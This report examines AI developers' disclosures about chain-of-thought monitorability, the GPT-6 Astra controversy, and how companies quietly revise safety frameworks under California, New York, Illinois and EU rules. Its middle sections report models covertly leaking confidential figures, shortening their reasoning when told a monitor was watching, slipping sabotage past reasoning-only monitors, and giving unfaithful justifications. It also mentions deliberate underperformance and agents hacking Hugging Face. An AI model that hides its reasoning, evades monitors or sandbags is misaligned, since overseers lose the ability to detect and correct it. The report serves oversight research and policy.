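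OpenAI partly filled the gap with experiments that deliberately applied training pressure to the reasoning. All but one of the experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model, and the properties OpenAI measured hardly changed. Redwood found this convincing for those properties, which included how confident the reasoning sounded. But the pressure might have a very different effect on whether a model occasionally admits to a dangerous aim, so Redwood asked for experiments on that.

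Redwood estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the accident had suppressed such admissions. Even if it had, Redwood thought the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something harmful. The main loss would be early evidence that something was wrong with the model's aims, and later models trained on its output might also omit such admissions.

The report's persuasiveness depends heavily on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. It looks very reasonable to a reader who assumes good faith, but is, in Redwood's words, "absolutely not convincing" to one who assumes that the company picked its evidence to persuade. Milgrom's buyer reads every document with that second assumption. Giving Redwood early access did improve the report. Redwood complained in the first version of its review that information was missing, and OpenAI then added answers to the most important questions. Outside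 criticism clearly changed what the company published in this case, through a private exchange before publication.

Redwood criticized Anthropic more strongly, mainly because its failures had recurred. Redwood accepted that the direct consequences were small, since the models were not yet very dangerous. But it worried that a company that can't reliably keep the reasoning away from its graders might also let other safety tests leak into training, and then draw false confidence from the results. Such slips will become more likely as companies hand more of the work to AI systems, which tend to do well on the parts someone might check and miss the rest.

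But in Anthropic's defence, Redwood said the company's argument that its models posed little risk did not depend much on being able to read their reasoning. Protecting that ability had therefore not been a top priority, and Redwood didn't consider the incidents typical of Anthropic's safety work. Anthropic had similarly described faithful reasoning in the Haiku 4.5 card as helpful but not crucial in the short term. It did occasionally rely on models' written reasoning, as in the Opus 4.5 card, where it argued that a model was unlikely to consistently underperform on purpose without sometimes writing down its intention.

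If Redwood is right about the priorities, companies take more care with the methods that their published safety arguments depend on than with other methods. Requiring a company to publish its argument would then have some effect on its practice, because the methods the argument depends on would get staff and attention. The requirement would also give the company a reason to base the argument on whatever it already does well.

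### Whether candour costs too much

In response to Anthropic's reports, Redwood Research published a post with "inadequate processes" in the title. In the same post, Redwood applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI had made a similar mistake, though it may not have known this yet. For some weeks, Anthropic looked more careless than OpenAI because it had reported its error and OpenAI had not. Grossman's buyers would not have given OpenAI credit for a clean record that it hadn't proved.

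Rewarding silence in this way should make companies less willing to report errors, but so far they have continued to do so. OpenAI published its report a few weeks after Anthropic was criticized, knowing about that criticism, and Google described its accident in October. Redwood thanked both Anthropic and OpenAI for their openness. Its review of OpenAI was noticeably milder, with good reason, because OpenAI had already built a tool to prevent a repeat. OpenAI had also shown its critics a draft, and other companies may decide to do the same. Google risked the least, because its training run never contributed to a product. These cases provide no evidence about errors that companies found but did not disclose.

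Softer criticism could help keep companies candid, but it would also remove much of the pressure to fix the problem. Greenblatt's original proposal, to press companies that say nothing, avoids this. Critics could ask every developer in what share of training episodes a grader could see the model's reasoning, and treat a refusal to answer as worse than an admitted 8%. They would also have to ask how the developer checked, because a company that has never scanned its training runs can truthfully say it knows of no exposure.

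## GPT-6 Astra: a drop in readable reasoning, disclosed at release

Once OpenAI, Anthropic and Google found the errors, they had little to lose by preventing graders from seeing their models' reasoning. Companies have more reason to resist outside pressure when the practice critics dislike also makes the product better or cheaper. OpenAI faced such criticism in September 2026 over GPT-6 Astra, which was much more capable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor through its written reasoning.

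### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI disclosed the drop in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which it published with the model on 3 September. In its tests, a second model, the monitor, read a record of Astra's work and answered a question about it, such as whether a planted hint had influenced the result. The monitor saw only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or all three.

A monitor that saw only the reasoning did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning, and one that saw everything generally did worse too. The main cause was that Astra's reasoning was shorter and more often empty. On several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer passages of similar length, but on others it remained. In one set of health questions, a planted cue shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a seemingly unrelated justification.

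A monitor that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but not always for a reassuring reason. In one test, both models covertly leaked the same confidential figures, but Astra was easier to catch because it usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtle tricks such as acrostics.

Astra could also do far more with no written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested this on mathematics problems and estimated that Astra could manage problems of about 30 minutes. In *Astra is hard to monitor*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he would have expected five to nine minutes from a model of Astra's general ability. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

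Astra had more control over what it wrote, too, and in one test it shortened its reasoning when OpenAI told it that a monitor was reading. When instructed to secretly carry out sabotage, Astra was much more likely than Sol to get past monitors that saw only its reasoning. It almost never got past a monitor that also saw its actions and looked for that kind of sabotage.

OpenAI released Astra because it judged the model to be better behaved than Sol. It had both models redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and its monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, against 2.8% for Sol, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. That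 check can't exclude tasks where a model suspected a test but didn't write that down, and Astra writes down less than Sol.

### How repeated computation replaces writing

Two days before the release, the news site The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model do more of its reasoning internally.

Most language models are transformers, which produce each word by passing their input through a fixed number of layers, perhaps a hundred. In one pass, a model can take only as many steps in sequence as it has layers. For a longer calculation, it has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in on the next pass. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, uses this fact to argue that long chains of serial reasoning must pass through the written text.

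A model with recurrent depth sends its internal state through some of its layers several times before it writes anything. *The Specter Of Neuralese*, an essay on the Astra controversy, gives the example of a four-layer model that runs its second and third layers three times. The state goes through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, for a total of eight steps. In general, a model with *L* layers that runs *m* of them *r* times takes *L* + *m*(*r* − 1) steps in each pass.

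Suppose a problem needs 1,000 steps in sequence. A model that can do 100 steps per pass needs at least ten passes, so it has to write something down at least nine times before its answer. With 200 steps per pass, it needs at least five passes and has to write at least four times. With 1,000, it can answer in one pass without writing anything down first. The model's internal states are lists of thousands of numbers, which researchers can't yet read the way they read text.

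OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on 2 September that the computation in the company's most advanced models, including Astra, was less than twice as deep as in GPT-4. His argument implies that a loop is no worse than extra ordinary layers, which developers had added for years without complaint. GPT-2 had 48 layers and GPT-3 had 96. But OpenAI reported a drop in readable reasoning between Sol and Astra, and the comparison with GPT-4 doesn't show how much deeper Astra is than Sol.

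Developers also have reasons to limit how many times a model repeats its layers. Repeating a layer doesn't give the model room for more knowledge, as adding a new layer would. Each loop also uses computing power that could have gone to written reasoning.

### What OpenAI confirmed about the cause

Pachocki called the press coverage confused, but *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (Infobae, 2026) noted that he did not deny the model was deeper. A week later, *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) still treated the architecture as a rumour.

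OpenAI was more definite about what had not caused the drop. It was "quite confident" that changes in architecture did not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, and fairly confident that there had been no significant direct grading of the reasoning. The statement about architecture concerns control, but recurrent depth would mainly improve what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Pachocki went further, saying that monitoring was getting worse for reasons unrelated to architecture, according to a translation of his post by the Chinese site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026).

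Mowshowitz accepted that greater capability explained much of the decline, but he thought the decline was too large for that to be the only cause. He also pointed out that Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, although OpenAI researchers had found in March that such training reduces a model's control.

OpenAI's later study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published on 10 November, gives his doubts some support. It used two indirect measures of monitorability: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. Models could do more without written reasoning when their base model (the model before reinforcement learning) predicted text better, and some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training data written by other models could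 increase models' control over what they wrote.

Architecture can therefore contribute to a drop like Astra's, but this general finding doesn't show how much it did. The measures are also imperfect, since models with more control over their reasoning were not always better at evading monitors, according to the Russian business magazine Инк. OpenAI still concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. If better text prediction causes much of the loss, banning recurrent depth would leave much of the problem in place. A company could prevent the remaining loss only by finding a remedy or slowing the progress it most wants.

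### Whether the criticism changed anything

The critics had new evidence that written reasoning is useful. METR and Redwood Research had just investigated how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who led the investigation, said it would have been much harder without the agents' written reasoning.

Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) collected some early reactions. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, was "extremely concerned" but didn't know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models. He worried that OpenAI could now massively increase the recurrence. Greenblatt feared that models would progress toward reasoning almost entirely internally, and hoped OpenAI would go no further. Mowshowitz thought preventing a race to the bottom might require laws. Mint's opinion column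 *Caution* accused OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of starting a more dangerous race for a commercial edge. Senator Chris Van Hollen pressed Altman over what he called alarming claims about the model and asked for a risk assessment.

OpenAI released Astra despite the criticism, which could hardly have changed the model because the first report appeared only two days before the release. By then, OpenAI had already chosen the architecture and paid for the training.

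The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, is a somewhat better test. OpenAI released it in November and reported that in some tests it evaded chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz, who quotes this in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, saw no plan to fix the problem. Eleven weeks may again have been too short to change a basic design, but OpenAI did not delay the release to restore the lost readability.

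OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to go ahead. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of multistep professional work at less than a third of the cost, and used 22% fewer output tokens on another test. Customers want shorter output because it is cheaper, but if the savings come from the reasoning, a monitor has less to read. Инк describes an earlier OpenAI finding that a smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power, which the company would have to pay for.

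The first Astra, by contrast, cost 50% more to run than Sol on the same tasks, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, so its appeal was its capabilities. OpenAI has not shown how much of either model's improvement came from recurrent depth, so critics asking the company to give it up can't tell how much would be lost.

OpenAI's stated plans did change. In September it wrote that it would not accept further degradation "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not specify the limit. In November, Pachocki wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that he expected further degradation. He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based partly on how well their base models predict text. Developers would not cross the first limit until they reached a concrete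 milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. A joint limit would keep a careful company from losing ground to its rivals, but it would not take effect until those rivals agreed to it. OpenAI could have enforced its own limit immediately.

These events can be read as a failure of disclosure, since OpenAI measured the problem, published it, took the criticism and released a successor that was in some respects worse. The disclosure can also be read as an early warning, since monitors that see both reasoning and actions still catch most sabotage and researchers have time to respond, as some have. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output, without using a monitor as the grader. It improved monitorability in all three of the tested kinds of model whose reasoning had become harder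 to monitor. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) asked every leading company to publish how text prediction relates to unwritten reasoning, as OpenAI had done.

The first reading fits OpenAI's own choices better. The research supports the second less than it seems to, because Bakker and Anwar had written about the idea behind their method before Astra came out. The warning about architecture also came from a leak, since OpenAI had published the measured drop but not the design. The news may also encourage imitation. Pachocki said he had replied partly to keep confused reports from setting off a race toward models nobody can monitor. A rival that believes, rightly or wrongly, that recurrent depth made Astra better has a reason to try it.

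### Five things to measure

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) treats Astra as a sign that pressure on a company's reputation may not be enough to preserve readable reasoning. The paper still calls for companies to report more, so that outsiders can follow the decline and each company can see whether its rivals are making the same effort. Davies and a different co-author circulated a first version in July, before the controversy.

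The paper describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions and proposes an indicator for each. It also assesses what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October, and gives all three the same marks.

| Condition | What a company would disclose | Current disclosure by all three |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning exists, and the model needs it for hard tasks | Raw reasoning and details of the architecture, to approved outsiders | Partial |
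| People can read it | An average legibility score from 0 to 4 | Partial |
| It reflects what the model computed | Results of several kinds of faithfulness test | Partial |
| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that escapes the monitor | Partial |
| It adds something to watching the model's actions | The monitor's results with and without the reasoning | Full |

The faithfulness tests check for three faults. One checks whether the reasoning mentions a hint that changed the answer. Another alters the reasoning to see whether the model depends on it. A third rewords the reasoning but keeps its meaning. A drop in performance would then suggest that the exact words carried a hidden message.

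Davies and Bearman chose the indicators from 21 candidates, which they scored from 1 to 5 on informativeness, the state of the measuring methods, outside verifiability, technical ease and how likely companies were to agree. Training pressure on the reasoning scored 5 for informativeness but 1 for verifiability. Companies also treat their training methods as valuable secrets. Davies and Bearman therefore preferred measured results to details of training, with architecture as the main exception.

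Their preference makes sense given Anthropic's accidental grading, which no outsider could have detected from the finished model. But results alone don't show why a model's monitorability declined. Readers of the Astra card learned that it had fallen and had to take OpenAI's word for what had not caused the drop.

Davies and Bearman conclude from their audit that all five disclosures are feasible, because at least one company has reported each of them. But on four of the five, no company got more than a partial mark. All three companies fully report the fifth, which Davies and Bearman scored lowest for outside verification. With only five disclosures this could be chance, but it is also what you would expect if companies prefer to make claims that outsiders can't check.

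To discourage gaming, the paper specifies what companies should disclose but not which tests they should use, so a company has no fixed test to train for. According to the paper, the indicators should also act as checks on one another, because a company's record would be inconsistent if it improved its faithfulness scores while more harmful behaviour escaped its monitor.

The second safeguard is stronger. If a company trained its model to write tidier reasoning, the legibility score would rise, but the faithfulness and detection tests might reveal that the reasoning had become less honest. However, a company that can choose its test can pick an easy one, and companies that use different tests are harder to compare, which Davies and Bearman themselves complain about. Even honestly reported scores need explanation. Astra hid the confidential figures clumsily, which raised the score of the monitor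 that saw only its actions and made reading the reasoning look less useful.

### Making companies justify the design

Two proposals published within two weeks of Astra's release go further, and would have companies explain their design choices as well as measure the effects. Greenblatt and two co-authors published the first, *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability*, on 10 September. According to Davies and Bearman's summary, companies would report each model's opaque serial depth, the longest computation it can do without readable intermediate steps, and outsiders would verify the figure. Companies would also share evidence, reviewed by a third party, on how different architectures and training methods affect monitorability. Each company would publish a policy stating which architectures could do damage, what evidence would rule that out, and how the company weighs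 monitorability against performance.

Six days later, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan published *The case for reasoning transparency* with the DeepMind Institute. It proposes preserving transparent architectures through company commitments, or possibly regulation, and scrutinizing training more closely. A developer that moved away from written reasoning would have to show that its model was no harder to monitor. Greenblatt's proposal would let a company openly accept some loss in exchange for better performance, but Shah and Dragan's condition would rule out that trade for a change in how the model reasons.

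These proposals could work earlier than the five indicators, because a company chooses an architecture before it pays for a large training run but measures the finished model's monitorability after spending most of the money. Reporting depth would also reveal a large increase in recurrence, the development Shlegeris and Greenblatt fear most, even if the first such models still wrote readable reasoning.

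But depth would have been a poor guide to Astra if OpenAI is right about the cause. A depth less than twice GPT-4's would have looked mild, yet monitorability fell substantially. The same dispute would arise over Shah and Dragan's condition. OpenAI could argue that the loops did no harm and that Astra was harder to monitor because it was more intelligent, while Mowshowitz would answer that intelligence can't explain the whole drop. To settle it, someone outside the company would need enough access to compare similar models with and without the loops.

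## Safety frameworks under the California and EU rules

Lawmakers have gone further on safety frameworks than the proposals that followed Astra's release, which would depend mostly on companies agreeing to them. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must give theirs to a regulator. Laws similar to California's take effect in New York and Illinois from 2027. Under the three state laws, each company decides which tests to run and how much risk is too much, and writes this in its framework. The state can then penalise the company for not following it.

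### Who must publish what

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, which are high-revenue companies that have trained or begun to train a very large general-purpose model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law, lists ten subjects that a company's published framework must cover. They include the thresholds at which the company would consider a model capable of causing a catastrophe, the safeguards it would then apply, its use of outside assessors, its protection of models against theft, and the risks from models it uses only internally. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gave expert help with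 a weapon such as a biological one, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaped its developer's control.

The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification. Whenever it releases a new or substantially changed model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, which it can do in a system card. A developer with a large enough model but less revenue only has to publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses.

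Other information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Developers also report critical safety incidents to the office. The public can't obtain either kind of report under the state's records law. Because the duty covers "any assessment", a company that assesses its internal models less often has less to report. But it can't openly stop, because its framework must describe how it assesses these risks.

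A company may redact its public documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must say what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed with the legislature to amend it, and the amendments of March 2026 brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, so that a company now risks up to $1 million the first time it breaks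 the law and up to $3 million after that. One difference that could matter for research methods is that California's law requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how it handles them. New York's financial regulator can also consider further publication requirements.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that this is the first state AI law to require companies to hire independent auditors. Most of its provisions take effect in 2027, but under the Senate's text (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), companies don't have to publish a framework or undergo audits until a year later.

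In the EU, the AI Act is binding, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply with it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), written for staff at AI companies. Meta has not signed, so it must show by other means that it complies. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their safety framework and, before releasing each model, a report on it. The public may see less, because signatories publish summaries of these documents only "as necessary" (Future of Life Institute, *Code of Practice Explorer*). The framework need only contain a "high-level description" of the company's processes (the Code, quoted in METR, 2025).

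The Code also regulates research methods directly. It recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before release, and generally calls for independent evaluators for a new frontier model. If a signatory's testing improves, publication is therefore only one possible cause.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025 |
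| Computing operations used in training | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | At least 10²⁵ |
| Company's annual revenue | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No threshold |
| After a revision of the framework | Publish the text and a justification within 30 days | Same as California | Same as California | Send the update, with a changelog, to the AI Office within 5 business days |
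| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

### Promises that a company writes for itself

California can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own framework, makes a materially false or misleading statement about complying with it, or fails to publish what the law requires. In New York, and in the Illinois Senate's text, the maximum rises to $3 million for repeated violations. These penalties make a company's published promises more credible, but they also give it a legal reason to promise less.

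Suppose a company promises that an expert will review every change to its training system, then makes 10,000 changes in a year and fails to review 100 of them. The company could owe up to $100 million if each failure counts as a violation, or up to $1 million if they all count as a single violation. If the company had promised only "appropriate review", the attorney general would struggle to prove any violation, even if experts had reviewed half as many changes.

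SB 53's ban on false statements exempts those that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but the law has no such exemption for a company that fails to follow its own framework. Anthropic, for example, used its system cards to give assurances about not training on written reasoning. If the state had challenged those assurances after the accidental grading came to light, Anthropic could have argued that it believed what it wrote. If Anthropic had put the rule in a binding framework instead, the accident might have been a violation.

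The fines alone may not change much, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the duty covers. A lawsuit would probably hurt a company more by damaging its reputation, and so might a framework that critics could mock as empty. SB 53 also lets a company weaken a precise promise before it would have to break it, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification. How well the law works therefore depends partly on whether readers notice what has changed.

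### How Zhu counted silent changes

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much of each framework revision companies announce. The study covers the twelve developers that published frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Zhu collected 43 framework files, nine related documents, and any explanations the companies had published for their revisions. Seven of the developers had issued at least two versions, and Zhu traced 710 commitments, old and new, through twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

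A commitment is any statement that binds the company to a practice, from as strongly as "must" to as weakly as "may". A change to a commitment is material if it alters the scope, the trigger, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a result. Rewording a commitment without changing its force is not a material change.

For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. If so, the company had announced the change. If the account named the commitment, or the group it belonged to, but not the direction or substance of the change, the company had partly announced it. Otherwise the change was silent. If *M* is the number of material changes in a revision, *S* the number of silent ones and *P* the number that the company partly announced,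 then

strict silent revision rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient silent revision rate = *S* / *M*.

Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. Version 2.2 contained 69 commitments, and only nine kept the same substance. Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56, strengthened four and added 26, for 86 material changes in all. In its account of the changes, Anthropic identified 28, partly identified 31 and didn't mention 27. The strict rate of unidentified changes, which counts the partly identified ones, is 67% (58 of 86), and the lenient rate, which doesn't, is 31% (27 of 86).

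Anthropic openly announced the most important change. In version 2.2, it had promised that if a model reached the level of ability that required its stricter security standard, it would pause training until that standard was in place. In version 3.0, it promises to delay development as needed only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening commitments of this kind.

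Anthropic was less clear about when it would test its models. Version 2.2 required a comprehensive assessment when a model's effective compute, a measure of the scale of training, had grown fourfold, or when six months of improvements had accumulated. Version 3.0 instead requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic announced the new schedule but did not say that it had dropped the fourfold trigger, so Zhu counted the change as partly announced.

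Two of the silent changes also concern how Anthropic investigates risk. It dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but that it didn't yet understand well enough to set thresholds for. It also moved its plans for security audits to a separate compliance document, where the wording is less specific. In version 2.2, Anthropic expected independent validation, checks on a sample of controls, and tests by renowned experts. The later document says Anthropic regularly tests its controls and has them independently reviewed. Neither text shows whether the audits themselves changed.

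### A threshold that lost its number

Zhu found that framework revisions repeatedly removed numbers from thresholds. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set a threshold for models that could lead, or had led, to AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0, published in September 2025, replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". In announcing version 3.0, DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its definitions.

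The "2x" was an example, marked by "e.g.", rather than a strict limit. Still, outsiders could use it to judge roughly what DeepMind meant by "substantially", and the years gave them a fixed baseline for comparison. After the revision, someone who thought that progress had doubled could no longer use the text to argue that DeepMind had reached its threshold. The revision also changed the wording about the model from "can or has been used" to "has been used". Under a literal reading, the ability to accelerate research no longer counts until somebody uses it.

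Fear of California's penalties is a poor explanation for this case, because DeepMind published version 3.0 a week before SB 53 became law, though the EU's rules already applied. The timing fits that explanation better for xAI. Under its framework of 30 December 2025, xAI considered a model acceptable for release if it was dishonest in fewer than half of the cases in a test called MASK. In June 2026, xAI replaced that limit with general criteria for acceptable risk. An attorney general could have checked a test score against the old limit, but would find it much harder to check compliance with the new criteria. xAI published no explanation for the change, so outsiders can't tell whether legal risk played a part.

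### What companies announced and what they loosened

Eight of the twelve revisions came with some kind of account of what changed. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partly announced. The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 30%, and the strict rate, which also counts partly announced ones, is 64%. The accounts showed more reliably which parts of a framework had changed. When Zhu counted sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

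Long explanations did little to reduce the share of silent changes. Anthropic explained version 3.0 in more than 14,000 words and had a strict rate of 67%. Google DeepMind explained its revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 in 358 words and had the lowest rate, 48%. Companies that listed more separate items tended to leave fewer changes silent, but with only eight revisions this could easily be chance.

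Companies loosened existing commitments far more often than they tightened them. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated them. If the 173 commitments that companies added are also included, each counted as a strengthening, the share of changes that loosened a framework falls to 48%. Which figure is more useful depends on what the new commitments require, because the counts don't measure how much each commitment matters.

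Zhu also counted mixed changes as weakenings, which raises the share slightly. For example, Meta changed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", but the new rule also requires strong evidence that the mitigations can withstand attack. Without the 54 mixed changes, the share falls from 75% to 70%.

Companies announced changes that strengthened their frameworks more clearly than changes that weakened them. On the strict reading, which counts a change as silent unless the company made clear what had changed, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, which counts a change as silent only if the company didn't mention the subject at all, the figures were 33% and 30%. Most of the gap on the strict reading therefore comes from weakenings whose subject companies mentioned without making clear what had changed.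 OpenAI left out one weakening altogether. It had promised to continue enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models, but later kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentions this.

Zhu considers two explanations. One is that specialists who write a changelog may describe the themes they had in mind and miss individual promises that changed, which would obscure weakenings and strengthenings equally. The other is the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described, which would obscure weakenings more. Zhu thinks the difference between weakenings and strengthenings fits decoupling, but does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything.

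The evidence for that difference is moderate. The difference appears in seven of the eight revisions, but in one of those it is only two percentage points and is based on four strengthening changes. Zhu's significance test also treats every change as independent, although the same people at a company probably described all the changes in a revision.

The coding has weaknesses. A Claude model helped with the first round, and Claude models did all the reliability checks, so no second person coded the commitments independently. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study. Two of the models scored about 0.6 for agreement with Zhu's final decisions on what companies had announced, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was about whether a company had announced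 a change fully or partly.

When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, while the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. The lenient rate therefore depends much more on who judges the cases. Nobody has applied the same measure to privacy policies or other regulated documents, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high.

The study also covers only what companies wrote. It provides good evidence that readers miss much of what changes in a framework, but little evidence about whether companies test their models differently.

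### Before and after January 2026

Silent changes did not become less common after California's duty to justify revisions took effect on 1 January 2026, as they should have if the duty had made companies more open. The strict rate rose from 60% in the three revisions completed before that date to 67% in the five completed after it, and the lenient rate rose from 23% to 35%. But across all twelve revisions, the share of changes that loosened existing commitments fell from 78% to 72%, which is evidence that companies did not rush to weaken them once those commitments became binding.

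Neither comparison shows what effect the law had. The earlier group consists of one revision each by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while the later group includes Meta, Microsoft and Naver, a South Korean company, so a change in the average could reflect differences in how companies write. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups. Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56% to 67%, while DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%.

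A difference-in-differences study would estimate the law's effect by comparing the change at companies it covers with the change at similar companies it doesn't. That would be hard here because nearly all the leading developers sell in California, leaving few others to compare them with. Companies may also have changed their practices before the law took effect, since they had known its content since September 2025, and signatories to the EU Code had been working under its rules since August.

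In December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic issued a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which promises a changelog and justifications in words that closely follow the statute. OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework to its older Preparedness Framework in May 2026. A company that treats the separate document as its framework under the law can put a modest set of binding commitments there and keep its more ambitious promises in a voluntary policy. Breaking the voluntary promises would then not incur the law's penalties, so the company would be under less pressure to make them vague but would also face weaker consequences for breaking them.

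### The companies' reasons

The clearest sign that the rules affected a company's written practice is a change Microsoft made to its framework. Microsoft promised in its first framework to discuss every six months how to improve it. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, and explained in its changelog that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". California and the EU both require a review at least once a year, so Microsoft lowered its own commitment to the legal minimum. Charnock and colleagues had warned that companies might lower their commitments to match a published standard.

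Microsoft's change is only one case, and the promise concerned a meeting. Microsoft may still hold two a year, or may never have held the second. But the company itself gave the rules as its reason, which is stronger evidence of their influence than the timing of a revision. It described the change as "adjusting", which doesn't make clear that the reviews would become less frequent.

Anthropic gave a different reason for version 3.0, saying it wanted promises that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment". It moved measures that it thought the whole industry needed into a set of recommendations. A company that pauses alone is at a disadvantage if competitors carry on, and they may build the dangerous model anyway. If a company no longer intends to keep a promise to pause, withdrawing it informs readers more accurately, but such a promise matters most when competition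 makes it hard to keep.

Other frameworks also take competitors into account. OpenAI's 2025 version allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection, and the changelog lists this provision. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 lets the company consider how much risk its model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Under such clauses, one company's weaker practice can lower another's standard without a further revision that readers could notice.

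Naver had timed its tests by a single measure of performance, but said it was replacing this with separate criteria for context, use and impact. The new method may well be better, but Zhu counts the change as a weakening because Naver no longer promises to test every quarter, or sooner if performance rises sixfold.

### Making companies list every change

California's law requires a company to explain why it changed its safety framework. The EU Code requires a changelog that states how and why the framework changed, but a company might satisfy this requirement with a line saying that it has refined its procedures. Zhu proposes an enumeration duty, which would require a company to list every material change to a commitment and the direction of each change, so that readers could check the list against the framework's text.

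Anthropic already does part of this voluntarily. It published a redline, a copy of the policy with every edit marked, for five of its eight revisions, though not for version 3.0. Zhu traced the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found five material changes. The redline showed all five, but Anthropic's two written summaries left two of them out or mentioned them only vaguely.

Zhu writes that a redline (a copy with the edits marked) would satisfy the new duty. But no text from Anthropic stated the direction of those two changes, so a redline alone would not provide everything the proposal requires. Companies could also bury an important change among hundreds of punctuation fixes. A signed list with a redline attached would serve readers better, since they could use each document to find gaps in the other.

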